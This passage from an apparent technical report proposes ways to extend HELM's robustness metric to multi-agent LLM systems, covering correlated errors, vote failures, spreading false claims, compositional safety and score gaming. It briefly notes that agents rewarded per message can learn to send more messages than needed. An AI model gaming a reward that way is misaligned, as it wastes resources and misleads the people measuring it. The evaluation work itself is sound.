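In the first row, skipping the check doesn't change the failure rate. A reader who sees only the 60 failures can't tell the two rows apart. Fault injection avoids this problem by comparing matched runs with and without the fault.

TraceElephant, a benchmark for locating errors, comes closer to providing the missing figures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports collecting 380 traces from three systems and keeping the natural mix of failures. Of these traces, 220 (58%) failed, but the benchmark contains only the failures.

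The cause of a failure may be unclear even in a single trace. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of the 95 runs. In 52 of the 88 Who&When runs, they placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake that people had labelled decisive. Across all 88 runs, they placed it earlier than that mistake in 37 and later in 11. Some disagreement is expected because the first error may not be the decisive one.

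Correcting a suspected cause and rerunning the task is an unreliable test when results vary between runs, because the second run may succeed by chance. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) recommends keeping the history of the failed run up to the suspected error, changing only that point, and checking whether the original problem is gone. It also found that a visible symptom can guide a useful repair without identifying a unique root cause.

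The annotations are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues had one instance of Claude annotate each trace and did no human check of its judgements beyond comparing them with the Who&When labels. They expect that a further human check might change some categories in their table of first errors. The content-filter crashes are more certain, because an ordinary text search found them.

Better tools could reduce the work of locating errors, but some are trained on artificial failures. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* describes AgenTracer, a model trained partly on runs with injected faults. Such a tool may be best at recognizing the kinds of failures researchers already inject, and could easily miss cases where an agent should have asked a question but didn't.

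## Why HELM's definition does not carry over to several agents

None of the multi-agent tests described so far computes HELM's worst-case score, although most of them share its basic method of changing one thing and comparing the results. HELM's formula was written for a single model:

Robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Every symbol in HELM's definition of robustness has a clear meaning when a model answers exam questions, but most of them become ambiguous when three agents book a trip to Lisbon.

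### The formula, term by term

In HELM, a "model" is one fixed program that takes in text and returns text. The Lisbon system also has a topology, tools, memory and software that carries messages, and a change to any of these can affect the result as much as a new model would. HELM can also present its questions in any order, but a system that remembers earlier trips may handle the fiftieth request differently because of the first 49. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with memory is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change to it.

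In HELM the testers choose every input xᵢ, but in the Lisbon system they choose only the user's request. They could test the worker separately with a fixed list of instructions, but that list would reflect how one planner writes instructions. If the company replaced the planner, the worker would receive different instructions and its old score might no longer apply.

HELM's invariance tests need a transformation Tⱼ that preserves meaning. Most people can agree that "teh" means "the", but the meaning of a message between agents depends on the agent that receives it. Suppose a tester changes the return date in the planner's message from "6 March" to "06/03". Most Europeans would say the meaning is the same, but a worker that reads dates in the American order would book a return flight for 3 June. Another worker might handle both formats, so the tester cannot classify the change as meaning-preserving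 without knowing which agent will read it.

As with a single agent, an early change also alters every later input. If a typo leads the planner to look for hotels before flights, the worker and the checker will read quite different text than in the clean run. The local robustness that Liang and colleagues measured requires inputs that are close to the originals, and these no longer are.

Altering each message separately doesn't restore HELM's design. With 20 messages and five possible changes to each, there are 100 single changes but 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, ways to combine them. This count also assumes that changing one message won't affect the later ones, but it will.

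Combinations of faults matter because the formula takes a minimum. Suppose three agents vote, and a tester makes one of them give a wrong answer. The other two still outvote it, so the lowest score over the three possible single faults is 1. If two agents fail together, the score is 0, but a worst-case score based only on single faults would still be 1.

The last two terms are the correct answer, yᵢ, and the score for a reply, m. Many combinations of flight and hotel would satisfy the Lisbon request, but a tester can check the dates and the total price. Judging a reply is harder when the hotel's agent negotiates the price. If the guest would pay up to 120 euros a night and the hotel would accept as little as 80, any price in between could be reasonable, so there is no single correct price to use as yᵢ. The tester also has to decide whether m measures the guest's result, the hotel's or both.

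HELM included only properties that a tester can judge through the model alone, so it would probably have excluded the robustness of a multi-agent system.

### Why agents' scores don't determine the system's score

Measuring each agent's robustness separately and combining the scores would not get around these problems, because the system's score also depends on which failures coincide and whether any agent repairs them.

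Suppose a job has 20 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time when the input contains typos. If the failures are independent and no agent repairs them, the system succeeds on about 36% of jobs (0.95²⁰). If all the steps fail on the same 5% of jobs, the system succeeds on 95%. If each step fails on a different 5%, the system never succeeds, because every job fails at some step. If the failures are independent but a checker corrects four in five, each step in effect succeeds 99% of the time, and the system succeeds on about 82% of jobs.

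Voting has the same problem over a narrower range. In the next table, three agents each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the majority decides.

| Where the mistakes fall | Majority's score |
|---|---|
| Each agent misses ten questions that the other two get right | 100% |
| The agents make mistakes independently | 97.2% |
| All three agents miss the same ten questions | 90% |
| Exactly two agents miss each of 15 questions | 85% |

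The 97.2% figure is the chance that at least two of the three agents are right (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). In the last row, the group does worse than any of its members. A tester who knows only that each agent scores 90% can't tell which row describes the system.

### Copies of one model

Three agents that run on the same model probably have a majority-vote accuracy between 90% and 97.2%. A typo in the user's request reaches all three agents, and they process it in the same way, so if it misleads one, it will often mislead the others. But if a fault garbles the request on its way to one agent, the other two still have the clean text and can outvote it. The same damage can therefore have very different effects depending on where it occurs.

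Research on ordinary questions supports the idea that copies share mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied Fermi estimation, or rough guesses at unknown quantities. Part of a model's error varied randomly between runs. These random parts were almost uncorrelated between two runs of the same model (−0.010 to 0.032), so averaging many runs would cancel them. The rest was the model's typical error on that question, which every copy shares and averaging can't remove.

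Using different models helps only partly. In the same study, the typical errors of two different models had an average correlation of 0.827, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less affected by extreme questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used HELM's own data, the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had made the models.

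When models make the same mistakes, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much correlation reduces the value of extra voters:

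Effective number of voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their votes. If ρ is 0.5, three voters are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and 100 voters are equivalent to just under two.

Sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer can still be useful when the model's wrong answers rarely match. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a result in which this method raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points.

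These results all come from unaltered questions. Since models share mistakes on those, they probably also share mistakes caused by typos, but the results don't measure how often.

### A vote that didn't clearly beat its best member

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tries to calculate a system's reliability from tests of its agents. Three agents read web pages about chemicals and listed each chemical's official hazard codes. The system kept every code that a majority of the agents reported. The researchers tested nine chemicals, ten times per agent.

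Their formula for the system's failure rate is:

System failure = V + (1 − V)Φ

V is the chance that the voting software fails, and Φ is the chance that at least two agents fail. The system's failure rate can't fall below V, no matter how many agents a developer adds.

The table shows failures on the seven substances with more than one code. It also gives the estimated failure rate when 80% of requests concern such substances. The ranges reflect different starting assumptions, not sampling error.

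| System | Observed failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.1–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the agents' results | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote was much better than the weakest agent but not clearly better than the best one. GPT-5-mini never failed, but the other two could outvote it. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about 4.3% of runs (10% × 43%). With a voter that fails 5% of the time, the vote's estimated failure rate rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which removes most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

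The calculation was somewhat pessimistic. If failures were independent, both weaker agents would be expected to fail together in about three runs, but they never did. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's came from three others. With so few substances, the lack of overlap could easily be luck.

The way the group modelled shared failures also limits the result. They defined the shared part as a fraction of the best agent's failure rate. Since GPT-5-mini hardly ever fails, the shared part is always small, and raising the fraction from 0 to 1 raised the upper estimate only from 6.1% to 7.1% with a perfect voter. The formula also doesn't account for causes of failure that the two weaker agents could share but that don't affect GPT-5-mini.

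Nine hand-picked substances are not enough to show whether voting helps. When the group counted failures by substance instead of by run, the ranges for the vote and the best agent overlapped. The method may be more useful than the numbers, because it makes the assumptions about shared failures and the voter explicit.

### When links help and when they spread mistakes

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) analyses how the number of links between agents affects a system. More links give each agent more opinions to compare, but also more ways to pick up a false claim.

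They first calculated how many neighbours an agent needs. In their example, 32 agents each have an independent 65% chance of being right. An agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours', and it needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

They then treated a false claim like an infection. If every agent has k neighbours, the average number of agents that one mistaken agent misleads at the start is:

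R = qτk

Here τ is the average number of times the mistaken agent passes the claim along each link before dropping it, and q is the chance that a neighbour adopts the claim each time it receives it. If R is below 1, the claim tends to die out. For the network to work, k must therefore be at least 16 but less than 1/(qτ). The table uses their value of 0.12 for τ.

| Chance of adopting the claim (q) | Claim dies out if k is below | Workable numbers of neighbours |
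|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | None |

The agents are equally accurate in all three rows, but no network in the last row meets both requirements.

The result depends on how agents distribute their messages. If each agent divides a fixed total amount of communication, b, among its neighbours, R becomes qb and no longer depends on the number of links. Comparisons of topologies are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report whether adding links also added messages.

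The assumption of independent opinions is probably the weakest part. If the agents' answers had a correlation of only 0.1, all 32 agents would be equivalent to about eight independent ones under the formula for effective voters. This rough calculation suggests that even a fully connected network might miss the 90% target.

An experiment with six copies of Grok 4.3 supports the theory less than it seems to. The researchers planted a false claim in one agent and counted how many neighbours adopted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, a third of the neighbours in each case. But each agent saw reliability ratings for its own source and for the false claim, and always followed the higher one. The false claim had the higher rating for two of the six agents, so the result follows from the design. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that this was a controlled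 test of following instructions and doesn't measure how readily agents spread false claims in normal use.

### Consistent agents, inconsistent system

A system can contradict itself even if none of its agents does. Suppose one agent gives the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, and another gives the Democrats 60%. Each forecast is reasonable alone, but the two add up to 120%. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four agents each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the year's largest US AI IPO. The sectors covered every possibility, but the estimates added up to 250%.

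Kotawala proved a theorem about systems in which each question belongs to one agent and the system copies that agent's forecast. In these systems, consistent agents guarantee a consistent system if and only if no extra rule links questions that belong to different agents.

The same idea applies to the Lisbon trip. If one agent may spend up to 350 euros on the flight and another up to 350 on the hotel, both can obey their limits and together exceed the budget of 600. If each limit is 300, checking each agent separately is enough, because any two allowed prices fit the budget.

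The theorem shows only that inconsistency is possible, so Kotawala also measured how often it occurred. He randomly assigned related questions to four models in 1,876 tests. The combined forecasts were inconsistent in 94% of cases where the probabilities had to add up to 100%, and in 33% of cases where the rule concerned the chance of two events both happening.

Differences between models explain only part of the inconsistency. When four separate runs of one model replaced the four models, 22% to 60% of the average inconsistency remained, depending on the type of rule. Stronger models reduced the average inconsistency by 39% on questions whose forecasts had to add up to 100%, but 97.8% of those forecasts were still at least slightly inconsistent.

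The problem disappears if every agent forecasts every question consistently and the system averages the results. But this multiplies the number of forecasts by the number of agents, and avoiding those extra forecasts is often the reason for dividing the work. Software can also adjust the combined forecast until it satisfies all the rules, but only if someone has written them down.

These consistency checks avoid one difficulty in HELM's formula, because a tester doesn't need the correct answer to see that 120% is wrong. But they can't replace accuracy, because an agent that gave both parties 50% in every election would always be consistent but rarely informative.

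### What "compositional" means

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) call a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it alone. A tester could approve agents one at a time only for a compositional property.

If safety means never asking to run a dangerous program, it is provably not compositional: agents that are safe alone can be dangerous together. Suppose sender 1 transmits the number 1 and then stops, while sender 2 does the same with the number 2. Receiver 1 asks to run a dangerous program only if it gets a 1, and receiver 2 only if it gets a 2. All four agents are safe alone, because the senders never ask to run anything and the receivers never get a message. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are dangerous together, because the receiver gets a 1 and asks to run the dangerous program.

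A list of approved agents also cannot cover every safe pair without covering an unsafe one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four agents would have to be on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 1 would then both be approved, but they are unsafe together.

The proof is about safety, but the date example shows that robustness can fail in the same way. If a planner writes the right date in either format and a worker follows every instruction in its own test, both could have perfect robustness scores and still book the wrong flight together.

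Franco and Gershenson's proof shows that a tester can't assume a combination of agents is safe just because each agent passed its own test. They constructed these agents for the proof, so it doesn't show how often real agents fail in combination.

### Treating the system as one agent

The best counterargument is that a tester can ignore the individual agents. The planner, worker and checker together receive a request and produce a booking, just as a single agent would. HELM doesn't identify which layer of a model caused a wrong answer, so a tester needn't identify which agent did. Franco and Gershenson accept a version of this argument, noting that a system of agents, seen as a whole, is "just a *bigger* agent", provided that it includes every agent that can send it messages.

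Treating the whole system as the model restores most of HELM's formula, with xᵢ as the user's request and Tⱼ changing only that request. The tester no longer has to decide whether a change to an internal message preserves its meaning. The test also needs no assumptions about independence, because the result already includes the effects of shared mistakes and repairs. ResMAS likewise bases its resilience score on the whole system's accuracy.

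A tester can estimate how often a system fails from a random sample of 1,000 requests, and the estimate will be about as precise for ten agents as for one. The number of agents matters to someone who wants proof that the system never fails, because the possible states multiply. If one agent can be in 1,000 different states, three agents can be in a billion combinations of them.

For a fixed team of agents with a clear task, testing the whole system is probably the best starting point. It measures what users care about most, which is whether their trip gets booked correctly when they make a typo.

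The main problem is that the final score does not show which agent failed. If typos reduce the success rate from 90% to 70%, the planner may have misread the requests, or the checker may have rejected good bookings. These problems have different solutions.

A good final score can also hide how much the system depends on one safeguard. In the chemical experiment, individual agents failed 37 times, and the vote corrected 36 of those failures. A tester who saw only the final results would have found one failure in 90 runs and might have concluded that the agents hardly ever made mistakes. The final results also would not have shown the cause of that failure. A call to Gemini was lost, which left only two agents, and one of them missed a code.

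The other loss comes when the system's membership changes. Replacing one agent creates a new bigger agent, and the old score may not apply to it. A company choosing among four models for each of three roles could build 64 (4³) different systems. With 100 tasks, five versions of each task and five runs per version, testing them all would take 160,000 runs. Testing each of the 12 model-role combinations separately would take 30,000, but those results wouldn't determine which system was best.

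Some systems change their membership while they run. Richard and colleagues point out that agents may gain subagents after a system has passed certification, so the system in use is no longer the one the testers examined.

The argument is weakest when outside agents take part. To test the Lisbon system as one agent, the tester would have to include the hotel's agent. But the hotel might replace its agent the next day without telling anyone, and the guest might then choose a different hotel.

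## What a multi-agent robustness evaluation would need to measure

Testers who treat a whole multi-agent system as one agent still have to decide what belongs to the system, what they may change, and what to report alongside the final score. Several recently proposed formal frameworks cover some of these decisions.

### Whether a formal framework already exists

HELM gave its users a definition of robustness, a metric anyone could compute, a shared set of tasks, and published comparisons between models. A multi-agent framework would need the same four things.

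*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a general framework. It scores AI systems on eight properties, including robustness, which it defines, following an international standard, as the ability to keep up performance in varied circumstances. For multi-agent systems, it measures robustness by how often the system keeps injected faults from spreading, resolves conflicts between agents, stalls or loops, verifies results correctly and stops at the right time. Each result is converted to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent).

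None of these multi-agent measures is in use yet, so there are no results to compare. The bands are also rather coarse. A team that stops 80 of 100 faults from spreading gets the same top band as one that stops 99, although it lets 20 times as many through.

Their definition leaves out attacks, which they score under safety. If a software bug changes the return date in the planner's message, the test measures robustness, but if an attacker makes the same change, it measures safety. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing a separate result for each kind of change, so that readers can group the results as they like.

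The Gradient Institute in Australia has published two guides for organizations that use several agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways such systems fail and how to test for each. In one example, a tester plants a wrong figure in a simulated supply chain and adds up the resulting cost of materials, overtime and shipping. The total is a computable measure of how much an error grows. But the group calls its work "a toolkit, not a prescription", and each organization has to build its own simulation.

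They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to predict the rate in real use. With a factor of 3, a 2% failure rate becomes 6%. The factor depends on how realistic the tester thinks the simulation is, so two testers could make different predictions from the same results.

The institute's second guide covers agents that belong to different organizations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend injecting faults wherever agents hand over work or use memory, tools and outside services, then checking whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it. They don't combine these outcomes into a score, and conclude that the field needs new standards for evaluating multi-agent systems.

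The IEEE activity *Development of Evaluation Techniques for Multi-Agent Systems* might eventually lead to such standards. Its public description gives goals, such as systems whose outputs people can audit, but no definitions, metrics, tasks or results.

Existing evaluations are also narrow. Of the 32 papers on multi-agent evaluation in one review, 26 measured poor coordination between agents with the same goal, while only five measured collusion, all through party games. The review sorts evaluations by type and doesn't propose a robustness score.

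*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys a selected set of papers and finds no open benchmark that covers all of task success, the efficiency of parallel work, the quality of collaboration and the overheads of collaboration. Zhang recommends that a future benchmark treat robustness to attack as a "first-class metric", much as HELM treated robustness to typos. The survey also defines an error amplification ratio, which is the number of later events that one corrupted event corrupts. If a wrong date corrupts four later messages, the ratio is 4.

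Two other projects have tasks and results, but neither measures the robustness of a multi-agent system. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of two to 100 agents and compared three models. It measured how well the agents coordinated but did not inject any faults. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on 100 scenarios and scored robustness separately from four other properties, but it defined robustness by how a single agent behaves.

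| Work | Definition of robustness | Computable metric | Shared tasks | Published comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raza and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but not yet in use for teams | No | No |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | No | Suggestions only | No | No |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| IEEE | No | No | No | No |
| Zhang | For attacks, without a formula | Several, including error amplification | No | No |
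| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes, for coordination | Yes | Yes |
| Qi and colleagues | Yes, for one agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

TAMAS already has a formula, shared tasks and published comparisons for attacks alone, and ResMAS has a formula for resilience to random errors, so the claim that no formal framework exists is too strong. But none of the work discussed here covers accidental faults, attacks and unfamiliar partners in one evaluation with all four parts. This is only a selection of the existing work, so a fuller framework may exist elsewhere.

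The rest of this section combines these proposals and the tests described earlier into one specification. It is this report's own untested proposal, not a published standard.

### Declaring the system

Before any test, the tester should publish a description of the system detailed enough for someone else to rebuild it. The description should cover at least the system's boundary, topology and models.

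**The boundary** separates the system from its environment. For the Lisbon trip, the planner, the worker, the checker and the software that carries their messages are inside. The hotel's agent is outside because the company that runs the other three can't control it. If the hotel replaces its agent, only the environment changes.

The score can depend on what the evaluation counts as part of the system. Including software that retries failed searches, like the software in Rabanser and colleagues' fault test, may make the system look much more robust than the agents alone. A person who approves each payment is also part of the system. The 2026 guide by Reid and colleagues suggests adding known errors to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload.

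The evaluation should record **the topology**, meaning every way one agent can affect another, including through shared files and message boards. The tester should check this record against the system's logs, because agents may have connections that nobody planned, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

The evaluation needs to record each model's exact version and each agent's instructions, tools, starting memory and step limit. Raza and colleagues also require recording the environment's version, the randomness settings and the rules for assigning work. The score applies only to the system described. If the company later gives the checker a new model, it should rerun at least part of the test.

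### Choosing the perturbations

The tester should next list the changes the test allows. HELM changed only the text of a question, but a multi-agent test can change six kinds of things.

| What changes | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The user misspells "Lisbon" | The same booking |
| Agent | The worker starts to invent prices | The checker rejects them |
| Message | The worker's message lacks the hotel price | The checker asks for the price |
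| Link | The worker can't reach the checker | The work stops before payment, or the message takes another route |
| Membership | A new worker replaces the old one halfway through | The same booking, without a second payment |
| Environment | Every hotel raises its price above the budget | The agents tell the user and don't book |

The tester has to fill in the last column before running the test. HELM's tests only required knowing whether the right answer stayed the same or changed. With agents, the right response may be to ask a question or stop, and a test that counted every missing booking as a failure would penalize a team of agents for staying within the budget.

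The list should also state how strong each change is, how often it occurs and how long it lasts. A single lost message is a much milder fault than a link that stays broken for the whole run.

### Extending HELM's formula

HELM's worst-case score needs only a few changes to work for a multi-agent system:

Robustness = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ E[m(S(Tⱼ, xᵢ), yᵢⱼ)]

S is the declared system and xᵢ is one of n tasks. Tⱼ is a perturbation from the list, which always includes the option of no change. S(Tⱼ, xᵢ) is what the system does with task xᵢ under perturbation Tⱼ, and yᵢⱼ is what should happen. The score m runs from 0 to 1. E is the expected score, which the tester estimates by averaging repeated runs.

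The tester averages the scores for each task under each perturbation, keeps the lowest average for each task, and then averages those lowest values over the tasks. If S is a single model with no randomness and every Tⱼ changes only the text, this is HELM's original formula.

Here is an invented example with three tasks. Each number is the system's expected score.

| Condition | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
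|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Typos in the request | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| A lost message | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| A replaced agent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The clean score is 0.80, the mean over the three perturbations is 0.71, and the worst-case score is 0.60. The worst-case score is lower than the average score under any one perturbation because the Task 1 score drops most when a message is lost, while the Task 2 score drops most when an agent is replaced.

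The tester should report all three scores. The mean is useful to a company that knows how often each fault occurs. The worst-case score is useful to a company that doesn't know this, or that expects someone to choose the fault deliberately.

Averaging before taking the minimum prevents one unlucky run from determining a task's score. The estimate still tends to be too low with only a few runs, so the tester also needs the unperturbed control used for single agents.

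### What to report beside the score

Two systems with the same worst-case score can fail in different ways, so the tester should also report containment, recovery, cost, harm, and how losses are distributed across users.

**Containment and recovery** rates depend on which runs the tester counts. Suppose the tester injects 100 faults and 90 reach their targets. In 60 of those 90 runs, no agent acts on the fault, so containment is 67%. In the other 30, the fault spreads. The system later repairs the damage in 12 of these and fails in 18, so recovery is 40%.

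Counting the ten faults that never arrived as contained would raise the containment rate to 70%, even though the agents did nothing to contain them. Some of the 18 failures might also have occurred without a fault, which the tester can check with matched runs without injected faults.

**Resource use** should include the tokens, money and time that the system spends detecting and repairing faults. A system that always recovers by starting again could have an excellent success rate but use twice its usual resources.

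A tester needs to count **harm** per task as well as per action. Raza and colleagues propose dividing the number of unsafe actions by the agents' total actions. They would call a rate of 10% "adequate" and a rate of 1% "excellent". A team that makes two unauthorized payments in 20 actions has a rate of 10%. If the agents also sent 180 unnecessary messages that counted as actions, the rate would fall to 1%, but the customer would lose the same amount of money. The tester should also report how serious each harm was and whether anyone could undo it.

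**Losses across users** need to be reported separately because an average can hide poor results for a small group, as with HELM's accuracy scores. An average loss of 5 points might mean that nine users in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses 50. When agents work for parties with different interests, such as a guest and a hotel, each party should have its own score.

### A single agent with the same budget

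A multi-agent system may do well simply because it uses more computation. Zhang points out that task success alone can't distinguish better coordination from the effect of running more agents in parallel. Comparing the team with a single agent helps, but only if the single agent is allowed as much computation.

Suppose a team of agents succeeds on 75% of programming tasks and uses twice as many tokens as a single agent, which succeeds on 60%. With as many tokens as the team, the single agent could try each task twice. If its attempts are independent, at least one will be right 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If software can identify the working program by running both, the single agent beats the team. The second attempt may not help if nobody can tell which one is right.

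Liu and colleagues used a single-agent baseline and calculated what they call the relative coordination cost:

Coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

The single agent received all the data and answered directly, while each agent in a team received only part of it. Teams of two running GPT-OSS-120B lost between 15% and 49% of the single agent's success rate. With 50 agents, the loss was between 80% and 100% on the two harder task levels.

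The researchers don't describe matching computation between the single agent and the teams. That probably doesn't weaken their conclusion, because extra messages and model calls should have favoured the teams, which still did worse. If the teams had won, the comparison would have been less fair to the single agent.

Testers also have to decide what "equal" means. Three agents that each use 10,000 tokens in one minute use the same total as one agent that uses 30,000 tokens in three minutes, but they finish sooner. It seems best to match the total number of tokens, or the total cost if the models have different prices, and report the time separately. The limit should stay the same in the perturbed runs, so that neither system can use extra resources to overcome a fault.

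### When the less robust system is better

A hypothetical comparison between a single agent and a team with the same computing budget shows why the tester should report both the scores and the share of performance each system retains.

| | Clean score | Perturbed score | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Team | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The single agent loses a smaller share of its performance to faults, but the team completes more tasks with or without them. A company that only wants the most bookings made correctly should choose the team, however often faults occur.

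The team's advantage shrinks from 10 points to 5. Liu and colleagues' formula gives the team a coordination cost of −0.14 on clean tasks and −0.08 on perturbed ones, where a negative cost is a gain. Raza and colleagues use the same formula but set negative values to 0, which would hide both the team's advantage and its decline on perturbed tasks.

The smaller advantage could change the decision if the team costs more to run, because three agents may need more maintenance than one even with the same computing budget. Suppose each correct booking is worth 10 euros and the team costs an extra 0.75 euros per task to maintain. The team's 10-point advantage on clean tasks is worth 1 euro per task, a net gain of 0.25 euros, but its 5-point advantage on perturbed tasks is worth only 0.50 euros, a net loss of 0.25 euros. The team is worth the extra cost only if faults affect fewer than half the tasks.

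A real test would also need enough tasks to detect the difference. If each system attempted 100 tasks once, the 5-point gap under perturbation would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. Each system would need to attempt about 720 tasks for the gap to be twice its standard error, if all results were independent. Giving both systems the same tasks could reduce this number.

### Too many faults to test

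The extended formula takes a minimum over every perturbation on the list, but the list can quickly become too long to test. Suppose five agents exchange messages for four rounds, and the tester can delay, shorten or falsify what an agent sends in any round. Three possible faults for each of the 20 combinations of agent and round make 60 single faults.

A run can contain more than one fault. Two faults can occur in 1,710 ways, because there are 190 pairs of agent-round combinations and nine ways to assign faults to each pair. Three faults can occur in 30,780 ways. If any number of faults can occur, with at most one per agent per round, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities (4²⁰).

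With 100 tasks and ten runs per task, testing each fault alone would take 60,000 runs, and testing every pair of faults would take 1.71 million. At 10 cents a run, the first would cost €6,000 and the second €171,000. This example leaves out changes to the task, the links, the membership and the environment.

Reid and colleagues similarly warn in their 2026 guide that testing can become prohibitively expensive. They add that agents adapt to one another over time, so a fault that is harmless in the first round of a test may cause harm later.

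### Random samples, targeted searches and fixed suites

Since the tester can't try everything, the choice of perturbations affects what the score means. There are three main approaches, which work best together.

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the mean score over the list, as long as every perturbation has a known chance of selection. It's much less reliable for finding the worst case. If 17 of the 1,710 pairs of faults cause a serious failure, a random sample of 100 pairs has about a 64% chance of including at least one. If only one pair does, the chance is about 6%.

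Qi and colleagues argue that the sample should reflect the situations an agent will meet in use, with extra weight on those where mistakes have serious consequences. The weights can change the score considerably. If a system scores 1 on 90 routine scenarios and 0.5 on 10 dangerous ones, its average is 0.95 when all scenarios count equally, but 0.82 when each dangerous one counts five times. Both figures are correct, so the tester should publish the weights before seeing any results.

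**Targeted search** uses each result to choose the next test. For example, the tester might run all 60 single faults, then test pairs of the ten that do the most damage, which means at most 45 pairs instead of 1,710. This will probably find more failures than a random sample of the same size, but it will miss pairs of faults that are harmless alone, such as two wrong votes out of three.

A search also gives each system a different test, so the results of two systems are comparable only if both searches used the same method and budget. The tester should then rerun the worst cases, because some will have looked bad by chance.

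**A fixed suite** gives every system the same perturbations, as HELM did. This makes systems easy to compare, but the suite stops being informative once they do very well on it. Qi and colleagues designed defences around the failures of one system and added them to all 13 systems, after which two had perfect scores. Those two may still have weaknesses that the 100 scenarios don't cover.

A tester could reasonably use a fixed suite to compare systems, a random sample to estimate the mean, and a search to find severe failures. The three results should be reported separately, because their average would not describe any real set of conditions.

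### Gaming the score

Once a score affects sales or regulation, developers have a reason to raise it without making the system more robust. The simplest way is to train the agents on the published perturbations. To limit this, testers can keep some perturbations secret and replace them regularly, although this makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

Developers can also choose a measure that makes a weak system look robust. A team of agents that does badly on clean tasks may retain a large share of its performance under faults because it has less performance to lose. A team that stops at the first sign of trouble will contain nearly every fault but finish little work. Reporting the clean score and the number of unnecessary stops would reveal both problems.

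Measures of communication have similar weaknesses. Zhang warns that agents rewarded for individual messages during training can learn to send more messages than the task requires. A benchmark that scores the share of relevant messages, as Raza and colleagues propose, might encourage agents to repeat relevant information unnecessarily.

The declaration may be the easiest part to manipulate. A developer could leave an unreliable tool outside the boundary or omit a kind of fault that the agents handle badly. An independent group should therefore choose the perturbations and approve the boundary.

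Raza and colleagues would have an independent reviewer check every submission and another evaluator rerun 2% of them. They would sample each organization at least once per cycle and pay extra attention to results close to a safety limit. These checks should discourage fraud, but they may miss isolated errors. If an organization submits 20 results and the evaluator picks one at random, the chance of picking a single wrong result is 5%.

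### Automated judges that make mistakes

A program can check a booking's dates and price, but someone has to judge whether an agent's explanation was misleading or its question was reasonable. With thousands of runs, testers usually use another language model as the judge. Its mistakes can distort the measured drop in score under perturbation, even if the score on unperturbed inputs is right.

Suppose a team's true success rate falls from 0.80 to 0.68. The judge passes 95% of successful runs but also passes some failed ones.

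| | Clean | Perturbed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Judge passes 20% of failures in both conditions | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Judge passes 20% of clean failures and 40% of perturbed ones | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

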